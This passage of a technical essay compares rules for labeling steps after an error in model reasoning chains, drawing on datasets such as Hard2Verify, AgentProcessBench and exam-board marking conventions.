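The price of the rulers in step 3 doesn't depend on the price of the pens, so step 3 keeps its label of 1 under the dependence rule. This rule gives the annotator more work, because they have to decide whether each later step uses the mistake and, if the chain recovers, when the mistake stops counting. Three datasets use versions of this rule, which differ most in how they handle recovery.

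### Competition proofs

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, told their annotators not to give credit for "error carried forward", the exam practice of accepting correct work based on an earlier wrong result. In their example, the first step states that 1 + 1 = 3, and the second adds 5 to that result and gets 8. The addition is right, but annotators must mark the second step incorrect because it uses the 3.

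The stated reason comes from mathematics competitions, where a proof has to be correct throughout to earn full marks. That justifies failing the whole proof, but it doesn't settle how to label the second step, because a proof with one wrong step falls short of full marks whether the later steps get zeros, ones or no labels. The annotation guidelines suggest a better reason, since they require a step's conclusions to follow from earlier *correct* steps. A proof is supposed to establish its conclusions, and a step that adds 5 to an incorrect 3 doesn't establish its result.

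In another example from the guidelines, a model splits a proof about all real numbers into a case for positive numbers and a case for negative numbers, but proves the first case only for integers. Annotators mark the conclusion of that case wrong, along with any later step that depends on it. The later case for negative numbers can still get full credit. If the proof as a whole omits a case, no existing step contains the mistake, so annotators mark the last step wrong.

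The benchmark uses 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and Pandit and colleagues kept 200 of them, with 1,860 steps in total. They employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of annotation and three of review, and the first grading took 90 minutes on average.

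The annotators marked 780 steps (42%) incorrect. The published percentages imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contain an error. Since each of these has one first error, about 620 of the incorrect steps, or four in five, come after the first error. The labels don't distinguish the later steps that contain new mistakes from those that are wrong only because they follow from earlier ones.

Pandit and colleagues asked verifiers either to label every step or to name the first wrong one. They scored both tasks with a balanced F1, which for steps is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of incorrect steps flagged. The first error can also be read off a verifier's labels for every step, so they compared that with asking for it directly:

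| Verifier | Every step | First error, asked directly | First error, from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 53.1 | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | n/a | 37.3 |

The weak verifiers accepted almost everything. GPT-4.1, for example, accepted 98% of the correct steps but flagged only 14% of the incorrect ones.

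The strongest models found the first error more reliably when they labeled every step. Pandit and colleagues suspect that this makes them inspect each step more closely. Of all 23 language models, 12 scored higher when labeling every step and 11 scored lower. A developer who only wants the first error may therefore still benefit from asking a strong verifier to label later steps. The comparison isn't evidence for the dependence rule in particular, because both prompts count a step based on an earlier error as incorrect.

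Newer models haven't clearly improved on GPT-5's score for labeling every step. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3. With the paper's own prompt, which asks for a list of defects and the steps that contain them, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5.

Opus flagged only 62.5% of the incorrect steps, and the labeling rule may account for part of this. In one defect report in the paper, the judge wrote that a false claim in step 3 undermines the rest of the case, but listed only step 3. A judge that reports each mistake only where it occurs will miss every later step that depends on it. However, GPT-5.4 did only slightly worse after the change of prompt, so asking for defects doesn't have to hurt performance much.

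### Process reward models trained under another rule

The prompts for the language models in these tests included the labeling rule. A PRM gets no such instructions, and its standard of correctness comes from its training labels. Pandit and colleagues adjusted only the threshold below which a PRM's score counts as "incorrect". A PRM that had learned a different rule could lose points for applying that rule correctly.

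In principle the loss could be large. A verifier that applied the conditional rule perfectly would accept every step that the benchmark labels correct and flag every new mistake, but it would never flag a step that only inherits a mistake. If all 620 or so later errors were inherited, it would flag 158 of the 780 incorrect steps, or 20%, and score about 34, slightly below the larger Qwen PRM's 35.5.

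But the imaginary verifier would score 100 at finding the first error, because the rules give the same labels up to that point. The Qwen PRM scored 37.3 on this task, compared with 78.3 in ProcessBench, where the solutions are mostly easier. The other five PRMs scored between 7.5 and 32.5. These figures are rough because, judging by the percentages, Pandit and colleagues seem to have scored most of the PRMs on only 100 solutions. Still, a mismatch over later steps can't explain such low scores at finding the first error.

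Harder mathematics and a stricter standard of proof are more likely causes. The annotators marked steps wrong if they lacked sufficient justification, whereas Pandit and colleagues describe PRMs as measuring only whether a step could lead to a correct final answer. The mismatch may well lower the scores for labeling every step too, but estimating the size of the effect would require separate labels for new and inherited mistakes.

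Methods that check a proof in pieces have the same mismatch. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion. The model then checks each module on the assumption that the results it uses are correct. A check like this would accept a step that correctly adds 5 to an earlier result of 3, even if the 3 is wrong.

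Producing labels for Hard2Verify requires another model call, which grades the original steps using the reports on the modules. With eight runs per proof, the method found about 90% of the incorrect steps, roughly as many as judging the proof directly, with fewer false alarms. Local checks can therefore help produce dependence labels, but something else has to trace the consequences of each mistake.

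### When an error stops counting

The Hard2Verify guidelines have no separate instruction for corrections. They may not have needed one, because Pandit and colleagues had asked the models for finished, exam-style proofs. In the shopping chain, the guidelines and the prompt for verifiers lead to different labels for the recheck in step 6. Annotators would give it a 1, since it follows from the prices in the problem and the correct earlier steps. But the prompt requires a correct step to be consistent with *all* previous steps, and step 6 contradicts step 2, so a verifier that took the prompt literally would mark the correction wrong.

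Corrections are much more common when a model reasons at length before answering. Yang and colleagues write their version of the rule for such solutions and call its two parts "error propagation" and "error cessation". In their worked example, a model must find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. One runner, Briana, covered 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, a speed of 1.6. In step 5, the model instead divides time by distance and gets 0.625.

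Steps 6 and 7 rank the runners using the wrong speed, so both get a 0. In step 8 the model rechecks the calculation, but it repeats the inverted division and calls it correct, so this step also gets a 0. In step 9 the model writes that 4 divided by 2.5 can't be less than 1 and corrects the ranking, so step 9 gets a 1, as do steps 10 and 11. Under the prefix labels that Jia and colleagues define, steps 9 to 11 would all still be marked wrong.

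Step 5 keeps its 0 even after the correction, but a common automatic labeling method can get this wrong. The method samples several continuations from a step and labels the step by how many reach the right answer. A continuation that repairs the mistake also reaches the right answer, so the mistaken step gets credit for the repair. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes a filter in which a language model checks whether a continuation succeeded by revising the step. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step.

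Yang and colleagues also tested how existing PRMs handle corrections. They built two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, while the solutions in the other contained mistakes that the model later fixed. They then measured how often each PRM judged the solutions correct:

| PRM | No errors | Errors later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
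| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that PRMs are worse at evaluating solutions with self-correction. This is a practical problem for anyone who uses these PRMs to choose answers, because they will reject many correct ones. But the drop in performance doesn't always mean the PRM is wrong. A PRM that had learned the whole-prefix rule should reject a solution containing a false line, and this test would count that as a mistake. The corrected solutions may also come from harder problems, which would explain some of the drop.

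### How much the rule contributes

Yang and colleagues used their rule to train a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million samples. A language model that was given the correct answer assigned the labels. When people checked sample labels, they accepted 96.3% of those from OpenAI's o1, but only 72.6% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% from GPT-4o.

When choosing among 64 solutions to each problem, the resulting PRM picked a correct one 81.6% of the time on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. On the 30 harder problems of AIME 2024, it tied with MathShepherd at 26.7%. When the PRMs guided a search by picking one of eight candidates for each step, it scored 75.0% on MATH500, compared with 74.0% for the next best, and 16.7% on AIME, compared with 13.3%, a difference of one problem.

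It also had the highest ordinary F1 (computed from precision and recall) for labeling individual steps, 0.828 against 0.768. However, the labels for this test came from o1 and from people whom the researchers had trained on the same labeling instructions. A PRM trained on such labels has an advantage in predicting more of them, whether or not the rule is good, so the F1 score mainly shows that the PRM learned the rule.

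Choosing among solutions is a fairer test, because the right answer to a problem doesn't depend on how anyone labels the steps. But the labeling prompt has a separate rule for the last step, which gets a 1 if its answer matches the reference and a 0 if it doesn't, and Yang and colleagues score each solution by its last step alone. The selection score is therefore trained to predict whether the final answer is right, and the dependence rule can affect it only indirectly, through what the PRM learns from earlier steps.

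They also compared their labels with labels from sampled continuations, using the same solutions for both. With 64 candidates on MATH500, the PRM trained on their labels scored 78.6% and the one trained on the sampling-based labels scored 76.0%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labeling rule, because their method also replaces sampling with o1's judgments.

In their closest test of the rule, they kept the same labels but cut them off at the first error. With 64 candidates on MATH500, the cut-off labels gave 78.0% and the full labels 79.2%. Because the full version has more labels per solution, they also added solutions to the cut-off version until the number of labels matched, and it then reached 79.2% too. This matched version was behind with 8 candidates but ahead with 16 and 32. With 64 candidates on AIME, it scored 16.7% against 23.3% for the full labels, a difference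 of two problems.

In this experiment, labels after the first error helped about as much as the same number of labels from extra solutions. Using them reduces the number of solutions needed, which is useful if solutions are hard to obtain, but the result isn't much evidence that later labels provide information other labels don't. The test even slightly favored the later labels, because selection uses the score of the last step, and a PRM trained on labels that stop at the first error rarely gets a label for the last step of a flawed solution.

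Yang and colleagues don't compare their rule with the whole-prefix or conditional rule on the same later steps, so much of the PRM's lead could come from o1 or the choice of training solutions. The lead over the average of the other PRMs grows from 0.4 percentage points on grade-school problems to 8.0 on AIME, where solutions contain almost five times as many words like "reconsider". We would expect this if corrections matter, but length could also explain it. The AIME solutions are more than five times as long, and Yang and colleagues name the mismatch between short training solutions and long test solutions as a key reason the other PRMs did worse.

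### Agents that act through tools

Fan and colleagues apply the dependence rule to agents in AgentProcessBench, whose 1,000 traces come from five models attempting 200 tasks, including answering questions, researching on the web and handling customer requests. Each step gets +1 if it is correct and helps with the task, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference. For example, a step gets 0 if the agent tries a valid web address and gets an error page. Without a neutral label, annotators would have to call that step either a success or a mistake.

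After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it or is causally related to it gets −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to a new subtask that doesn't depend on it.

The rule lists these two exits together, but they work differently. In the shopping chain, step 3 is independent of the error, but step 4 uses the £14 again. If moving on to the rulers ended the penalty for good, step 4 would not be penalized, so the annotator has to exempt only the steps that are independent. The correction in step 6 replaces the £14 itself, so later steps are no longer penalized for the error unless the model goes back to the old price.

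An agent's correction also differs because it may not undo the damage. Fan and colleagues note that tool use can have irreversible effects, such as sending an email with errors or deleting an essential file. An agent that admits it deleted the wrong file can earn positive labels again even though the file may be gone, so the labels measure only whether the agent's current step is sound.

The rule makes some of the benchmark's own statistics harder to interpret. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 64.6% of the steps in failed runs were incorrect, compared with 14.0% in successful runs. One wrong action followed by nine steps that rely on it gives ten negative labels, so these labels can't confirm Fan and colleagues' inference that failure comes from accumulated mistakes rather than a single wrong action.

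The same effect can inflate the share of correct steps for an agent that gives up early. An agent that makes a mistake in step 4 and stops has three correct steps out of four, while one that continues to step 10 on the same false assumption has only three out of ten. The smallest of the five models had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, which Fan and colleagues attribute to its stopping early. They recommend also looking at the position of the first error.

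Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps and found the first error, or correctly reported none, in 65.8% of traces. The best open-source model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, scored 68.5% and 52.0%. Both models gave +1 too readily and had the most trouble with neutral steps. The rule is at least consistent enough for a model to learn. After reinforcement learning on 800 of the traces, a model's agreement with the human labels on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

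Unlike the other two projects, this one includes a direct test of the rule. Judges had to choose the best of eight runs on GAIA, a set of research tasks, using their labels for each step together with a verdict on the whole run. Fan and colleagues compared judges who followed the dependence rule with the same judges labeling each step independently:

| Judge | Dependence rule | Each step judged independently |
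|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |

Fan and colleagues suggest that the rule helps judges that can reliably follow an error through later steps. The results fit this explanation, but I infer from the percentages that the set had only 53 tasks, so the three differences are seven, three and two tasks. I think this is modest evidence for giving the rule to a capable judge. It doesn't show that a PRM trained on dependence labels would choose better.

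### Partial dependence

A later step can rely on only the sound part of a flawed result. In the Hard2Verify example, the model proves its claim for positive integers and then states it for all positive numbers. If a later step applies the claim to the number 4, it uses a case the model did prove but cites a conclusion that annotators have marked wrong. The Hard2Verify guidelines fail any step based "in any way" on an incorrect one, so the step gets a 0. A more lenient annotator could reasonably pass it, since the proof would still hold if the model had stated only the weaker claim. The step would also pass under the *AudioProcessBench* version of the rule, because the false part was not "load-bearing".

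Long steps can mix affected and unaffected work, as step 6 does in the example with the runners. It correctly calculates three speeds but then ranks all five runners using the wrong speed for Briana, so the whole step gets a 0. Shorter steps would fix that example, but they don't always help. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a model that drops a pair of parentheses while simplifying a logical expression. Some of its later steps are valid for the altered expression. If a model copies out the whole expression each time it simplifies one part, every new line repeats the error, even when the part being simplified is unaffected. The researchers avoided having to label such steps by discarding everything after the first error.

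### Implicit dependence

It can be unclear whether a model used an earlier mistake, as with "So £40 is enough" in the shopping problem. For agents, it can also be unclear what counts as depending on a mistake. Suppose an agent misreads a page, concludes that a hotel is full and searches for other hotels. The search is sensible and doesn't use the false claim as a premise, but the agent probably wouldn't have made it without the mistake. The search could get −1 under Fan and colleagues' rule, which includes steps "causally related" to a mistake, but could pass under a rule that considers only premises.

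A judge can't see what the agent would have done without the mistake. Running the agent again from a corrected step would give some evidence, but the result could also differ by chance. For proofs, Barkallah and colleagues require each module to state its premises, which makes the dependence explicit. However, a language model adds those premises afterward and may not recover the ones the original proof used. For this reason, they include an optional check that compares the rewritten proof with the original.

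A step's label can also depend on what comes after it. The prompt that Fan and colleagues give their judges allows a 0 for a false statement that no later step relies on, but requires −1 if one does. The judge must also evaluate each step using only the information available at that point. It can't follow both instructions, because it can't tell whether a false statement is harmless without using the later steps. A PRM that scores steps as the model writes them has the same problem, since the same step could need different labels in two solutions that are identical up to that point.

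### Incomplete corrections

A recheck that repeats the mistake, like step 8 in the runners example, is easy to label. Labeling is harder when a model fixes one mistake but leaves another.

In one version of the shopping chain, wrong prices for the pens (£14) and the rulers (£4) cancel to give the correct total of £28. If the model then rechecks the pens, corrects their price to £12 and recalculates the total as £26, it has removed a real error but its total is now wrong.

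Both of the instructions from Yang and colleagues apply to this step. It corrects an earlier mistake, so it should get a 1, but it also builds on the wrong price of the rulers, so it should get a 0. Absolute correctness supports the 0, because the new total depends on an error. A 0 would give the correction the same label as a step that repeats the £14, which was also a drawback of the whole-prefix rule. A neutral label would distinguish the two steps, but it would group the correction with a failed web request. Splitting the step works better here. "The pens cost £12" gets a 1, and "the total is £26" gets a 0 until the model also corrects the price of the rulers.

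## Judging each step on the premises it was given

Splitting doesn't help with step 4 of the shopping chain, because it is a single sum. A labeler has to either fail it for its wrong total or pass it for its correct addition, as the conditional rule does. Examiners face the same choice when a pupil carries a wrong number through a calculation, and several examination boards have published rules for such cases.

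### Error carried forward in exams

Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* defines "e.c.f." as "error carried forward". If a learner carries a wrong value into later stages of a calculation, examiners can still award the marks labeled e.c.f., provided the later working is correct given the mistake. This is meant to avoid penalizing a learner more than once for the same mistake. In A-level physics, the English exam board AQA normally deducts only one mark for an arithmetic error (AQA, 2020).

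SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024), from Scotland, requires markers to mark all the working after an error, even if the pupil showed a fundamental misunderstanding early on. This fits the board's general principle that pupils gain marks for the skills they demonstrate and don't lose marks for errors. For example, a pupil who correctly adds 10, 14 and 6 has shown that they can add, even if the 14 came from an earlier mistake.

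The boards also limit this credit. Cambridge International allows it only for marks that the scheme labels e.c.f., and AQA expects to allow it mainly in calculation questions. SQA's markers give credit only if the later work is about as difficult as the question intended. In one example, a candidate miscopies an equation so that it is no longer quadratic, and loses the next mark. The International Baccalaureate (IB)'s 2011 *Further mathematics paper 2 SL markscheme* similarly let examiners award fewer marks if an error made the question much simpler. The reason is that a mark for solving a quadratic equation shouldn't go to someone who solved a linear one.

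The same IB scheme withheld marks if the error led to an inappropriate value, such as a sine of 1.5. No real angle has a sine above 1, so a candidate who got that result had a clear sign of a mistake.

SQA also makes an exception for questions that begin "Show that", in which the candidate has to reach a stated result. A candidate who made an earlier error normally can't get the last mark. Correct work from a wrong value won't usually lead to the stated result, so a candidate who gets there has probably made another mistake or forced the answer. These questions are similar to the competition proofs for which Pandit and colleagues give no credit for error carried forward.

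More recent IB instructions, such as those in the May 2025 *Mathematics applications and interpretation paper 1 TZ2 HL markscheme*, use two standards. Within one part of a question, a candidate who has made an error gets no further accuracy marks for work that uses it, but can still get method marks. If the shopping problem were a single part, step 4 could earn a method mark for adding the three costs, but no accuracy mark for £30. If part (a) asked for the total and part (b) for the change, step 5 could earn full marks in part (b). Accuracy marks within a part work like the dependence rule, while method marks and credit carried into later parts work like the conditional rule.

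Exam practice supports the conditional rule if labels are meant to show what a model can do. Zeros for steps 2, 4 and 5 would suggest that the model has trouble with multiplication, addition and subtraction, when its only mistake was in multiplication. The distinction doesn't help a customer who wants to know how much change to expect.

### Checking a step against the premises it cites

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a verifier on the conditional rule. They call a step valid if it follows from the question, its context and all the earlier steps, and a chain valid if every step is valid. The model that solves the problem numbers each fact in the question and each step of its solution, and lists the numbers of the statements that each step uses. The verifier then receives one step and only the statements listed for that step,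 rather than the full question and all the earlier steps.

To judge step 4 of the shopping chain, the checker would receive the three costs (£10, £14 and £6) and the claim that the total is £30. It couldn't detect that the £14 came from a multiplication error in step 2, but it wouldn't need to, because it checks that step separately.

When Ling and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo check whole solutions, it accepted 97% of the valid ones but caught only 7% of the flawed ones. When it instead checked each step against the premises that step cited, it accepted 85% of the valid solutions and caught 54% of the flawed ones.

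Those two tests also used different solution formats and prompts. In a cleaner comparison, Ling and colleagues kept the format the same and checked one step at a time, but showed the verifier either every earlier statement or only the cited ones. The verifier accepted 66% of the valid reasoning and caught 48% of the flawed reasoning when it saw every statement, compared with the same 85% and 54% when it saw only the cited ones. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The samples were small, with 50 valid and 50 flawed cases for each of six tasks, and results varied widely between tasks. The verifier caught 84% of the flawed cases in grade-school mathematics, but only 6% in a task of joining the last letters of words, where each step depends on all the steps before it. Language models have also become much better at checking long solutions since 2023, so hiding irrelevant statements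 may help them less.

Ling and colleagues also used the verifier to choose answers. They sampled ten solutions per problem, discarded any solution with a failed step, and took a vote among the rest. Final answers were slightly less accurate than with a vote among all ten, partly because the verifier discarded solutions that had the right answer but flawed reasoning. In one example, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but listed only the second fact as a premise. The verifier failed the step because 0.46 doesn't follow from that fact alone.

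A verifier that sees only the cited premises can also pass a step it should fail. Suppose step 4 had cited only the notebooks and the pens, and had given the total as £24. The addition is correct, so a verifier without information about the rulers would probably pass the step. It would need the shopping list to catch the omission.

### Why local checks can be enough

Proof checkers, programs that verify formal proofs, also work one step at a time. They check that each line follows from the lines it cites by an accepted rule of inference, without separately checking whether the cited lines are true. This is safe because every cited line is an axiom, an assumption of the theorem, or an earlier line that has passed its own check. So if every line passes, conditional and absolute correctness agree for the whole proof, as they do in a reasoning chain before its first error.

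A proof checker rejects a proof that contains an invalid line, so nobody relies on the lines after it. A dataset that keeps labeling steps after the first error doesn't have this protection, and a reader who thinks the label 1 on step 4 means £30 is correct will be misled.

The best argument for conditional labels is that they preserve information that the other labels lose. Suppose an annotator also records which earlier steps each step uses. Let vₜ be the conditional label of step t, aₜ its absolute label, and U(t) the set of earlier steps it uses. Then

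aₜ = vₜ × ∏ aⱼ, with the product taken over every step j in U(t)

Step 4 uses steps 1, 2 and 3, so its absolute label is 1 × (1 × 0 × 1) = 0. Step 5 uses step 4, so its absolute label is also 0. Step 6 uses steps 1 and 3 and the prices in the problem, so if its conditional label is 1, its absolute label is also 1. These labels match those under the dependence rule. The whole-prefix and first-error labels are easier to recover, since they depend only on the position of the first 0.

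Conditional labels can't be calculated from dependence labels. A dependence label of 0 for step 4 doesn't show whether the model added wrongly or used a wrong number from an earlier step, so nobody can tell how many of the later errors in Hard2Verify are new. Dependence labels can be recovered from conditional labels, but only with a record of which steps each step uses, and for steps like "So £40 is enough" it may be impossible to know what the model used.

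### Checking a step against everything before it

Other verifiers give the judge the whole solution so far and leave it to work out what each step relies on. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, define the correctness of a step as a function of the problem P, the history H and the step s:

V(sᵢ | P, Hᵢ₋₁) = ∏ⱼ [1 − eⱼ(P, Hᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)]

Here eⱼ is 1 if the step contains an error of type j, such as circular reasoning or a guess from a few examples, and 0 otherwise. A step with any error is incorrect, and so is a solution with any incorrect step.

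Guo and colleagues describe H as the history of preceding *valid* steps, but their formula for it includes every preceding step. Step 4 of the shopping chain uses the £14, so its total follows if H contains every step but not if H contains only the valid ones. Their system, ParaStepVerifier, checks all the steps in parallel, so it can't remove the invalid ones from the history first. The judge sees the £14 and must decide whether £30 follows from it. However, the prompt also requires a correct step to be mathematically sound, so a judge that noticed the wrong price could reasonably fail step 4 too.

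This ambiguity doesn't affect the published results, because Guo and colleagues score only the verdict on the whole solution, and step 2 is enough to fail it. They tested the system on solutions to 204 competition problems, which mathematics graduate students had checked. For the 146 problems that ask for a final answer, 80.1% of the answers were correct, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning.

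The table gives F1 scores for identifying flawed solutions. Some of the prompts included a list of common types of error to look for:

| Judge | Whole solution | Step by step | Whole solution, with error list | Step by step, with error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

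For three of the four judges, the error list alone helped more than step-by-step checking alone. With the list in place, step-by-step checking added between 0.6 and 7.6 points. It also let Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost an estimated $0.97 for the whole test, match the 83.3 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on whole solutions for $9.32.

Part of the gain may come from stricter judging. About 60% of the solutions to the 146 problems were flawed, so a judge that rejected every solution would get an F1 of about 75. A system that fails a solution for a single bad step will tend to reject more solutions, which can raise the F1 score here. The experiment therefore gives some support for checking steps separately, but it doesn't compare the conditional rule with any other way of labeling later steps.

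The judge's prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* is more explicit about where a mistake began. The judge filters the labels obtained from sampled continuations. It accepts a step that is "logically sound and mathematically valid" given the problem and the steps before it, and counts a later correction against the step only if the mistake began there. Step 4 should pass because the mistake began in step 2, even though the recheck replaces step 4's total.

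The final labels don't always follow this standard. A step gets a 1 if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer without having to fix that step. To get from a total of £30 to the correct £12 in change, a continuation normally has to correct the mistake about the pens. If none of the eight does, step 4 gets a 0. The label for a valid step after an error therefore depends on how well the sampling model finds the error.

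The filter raised the trained PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3, and further training on partly revised labels raised it to 57.4. ProcessBench tests only the first error, so these scores don't show how the PRM treats later steps, but an example in the paper does. A model is asked to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. It factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. It then picks 3 and 481 and correctly adds them to get 484. The final PRM scores the false claim 35.8 out of 100 and the next three steps 41.2, 28.7 and 26.9.

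The researchers present these low scores as a success because the PRM "propagates the penalty forward". Under the conditional rule, the addition should have scored highly. They wanted a PRM that follows something closer to absolute correctness, even though they gave their judge something close to the conditional rule. The sampled continuations may have produced this behavior, because a model that has already made an error often fails to recover, so many later steps get a 0.

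### Contradictory premises

In the definitions that Ling and colleagues and Guo and colleagues use, a step may draw on everything before it. Since a contradiction implies any statement, the two conflicting prices for the pens are then enough to derive change of £1,000. After step 5, a model could continue:

- The pens cost £14 and also £12, so 14 = 12.
- Subtracting 12 from both sides gives 2 = 0.
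- Multiplying both sides by 495 gives 990 = 0.
- Adding 10 to both sides gives 1,000 = 10.
- The change is £10, so it is £1,000.

Each line follows from earlier ones. On a literal reading of the conditional rule, all five get a 1.

Judging each step only on the premises it uses stops a model that jumps straight to the absurd result, but it doesn't stop the derivation above. The first line of that derivation cites both contradictory prices, so a verifier given exactly the cited premises would still have to pass it.

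Another reply is to require that the premises be relevant to the conclusion. Logicians have developed relevance logics, in which a contradiction about the price of pens doesn't imply a statement about the weather. This doesn't obviously help with the £1,000, though, because every line in the derivation uses the one before it, and all of them are about amounts of money or plain numbers.

A stricter rule would require each step to follow from premises that are consistent with each other and with basic arithmetic. The first line of the derivation then fails because it uses two prices for the same pens, and the next line fails because it starts from 14 = 12. Steps 4 and 5 still pass because notebooks can cost £10, pens £14 and rulers £6 without contradiction. The annotator has to treat "the pens cost £14" as a given price and ignore the false multiplication that produced it.

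This rule needs an exception for steps that use a contradiction to reject one of the premises behind it. "The pens can't cost both £12 and £14, so step 2 is wrong" is good reasoning, and proofs by contradiction use the same kind of inference. Ordinary solutions are unlikely to contain anything like the £1,000 derivation, so for most datasets the problem is how to word the rule carefully. The loophole would be more serious if a model could gain from exploiting it.

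### Corrections contradict earlier text

Judging each step on the premises it uses also determines the label for step 6, which is a question mark in the original table. The recheck mentions the price of the pens in order to replace it and doesn't need the £14 as a premise, so step 6 gets a 1.

A step that corrects an earlier error would still fail if it also had to be consistent with all previous steps, as the Hard2Verify prompt requires. The noise-aware judge's prompt lists inconsistency with the history as a possible flaw, and the prompt in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* asks for a separate consistency score, so a judge who took either prompt literally could mark the correction down.

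If the judge fails corrections for inconsistency, the filtering in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* would more often remove them from the data than label them wrong. Part of the training data already had labels based on sampled continuations, and the paper kept a positively labeled step there only if the judge also gave it full scores. A successful recheck would probably have a positive label, because it leads to the right answer. If the judge then failed it, the step would be dropped, so the PRM would see fewer corrections but wouldn't learn that they are bad.

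Without the consistency requirement, a verifier could also pass a step that relies on a value the model has already corrected. Suppose the model corrected the total to £28 in step 6 and then wrote "The change is £10" in step 7. This follows from the £30 in step 4, which is still in the chain, so a verifier that checked step 7 against step 4 alone would pass it.

The natural fix is to remove a statement from the available premises once the model has retracted it. Similarly, SQA exam markers ignore crossed-out working if the candidate has replaced it. However, a language model doesn't cross anything out. It may announce a "recheck" or just write a different total and continue. In similarly unclear cases, where a candidate makes several attempts with the same strategy and doesn't identify the final answer, SQA markers mark them all and award the lowest mark.

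An annotator using the conditional rule has to decide when a correction has replaced an earlier result, much as the dependence rule requires. The conditional rule is easier to apply in one respect, because the annotator doesn't have to trace the effects of a mistake that the model never corrects.

### Fluent work from a false premise

The most common worry about the conditional rule is that a long, fluent derivation from a false premise gets nearly full marks. In an example from Ling and colleagues, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her 27 and 19 more pennies. The task is to find how many pennies she has now, and the correct answer is 63. The model converts the quarters into 250 pennies and starts from 267 instead of 17. If it then added the gifts correctly, it would get 313, and every step after the first would be valid.

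If the verifier catches the error in the first step, the solution fails, and the 1s on the later steps don't matter. Ling and colleagues report that their verifier missed it. The later checks couldn't catch it either, because each of them takes the 267 as given. Conditional checking is therefore only as reliable as the check on the step where the mistake occurs. A judge who rereads the problem at every step has more chances to notice that Melanie can't have 313 pennies, though one who misread "pennies" once may well misread it again.

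The other part of the reply concerns how step labels are combined into a score for the solution. Suppose a 50-step solution makes its only new mistake in step 2, and everything after that is valid but useless. Its conditional labels average 0.98 and its whole-prefix labels average 0.02, but the product is 0 in both cases. Ling and colleagues and Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by rejecting the whole chain if any step fails. The noise-aware PRM, however, selects solutions by their average step score. That would be a poor choice for a PRM that had learned the conditional rule perfectly, though what a PRM would learn from conditional labels is a separate question.

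The exam boards' exceptions suggest further limits. If step 2 had priced the pens at £41, the total would have been £57 and the change −£17. The subtraction is valid, but a customer can't receive negative change, so the model should have looked for a mistake. An annotator could follow the IB's rule about impossible values and mark step 5 wrong for accepting the result. This is compatible with the conditional rule if the instructions treat accepting an impossible value as a new mistake.

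SQA's condition about difficulty is harder to adopt. If a model misreads an Olympiad problem as a much easier one and solves that one correctly, the conditional rule gives every later step a 1. An examiner would withhold most of the marks because the candidate never did the difficult part. To do the same, an annotator would need a reference solution and would have to judge each step's difficulty as well as its correctness.

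## Recording new errors and inherited errors separately

Step 4 of the shopping chain gets a 1 under the conditional rule, because the sum is right, and a 0 under the dependence rule, because the sum uses a wrong price. Both labels are accurate, but a single 0 or 1 can record only one of these facts. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes a choice between a step's "local correctness" and its contribution to the final answer. A dataset can avoid this choice by giving each step one label for whether it makes a new mistake (a native error) and another for whether it uses a false earlier result. A step that uses a false earlier result but makes no new mistake is a propagated error.

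### Right values from wrong calculations

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made a similar separation when studying how language models calculate. The researchers tested models on long multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum. Each task has a known algorithm, so they could draw the correct solution as a computation graph, in which every node is a value and arrows connect it to the values used to calculate it. They then drew a second graph from the model's written working and compared the two.

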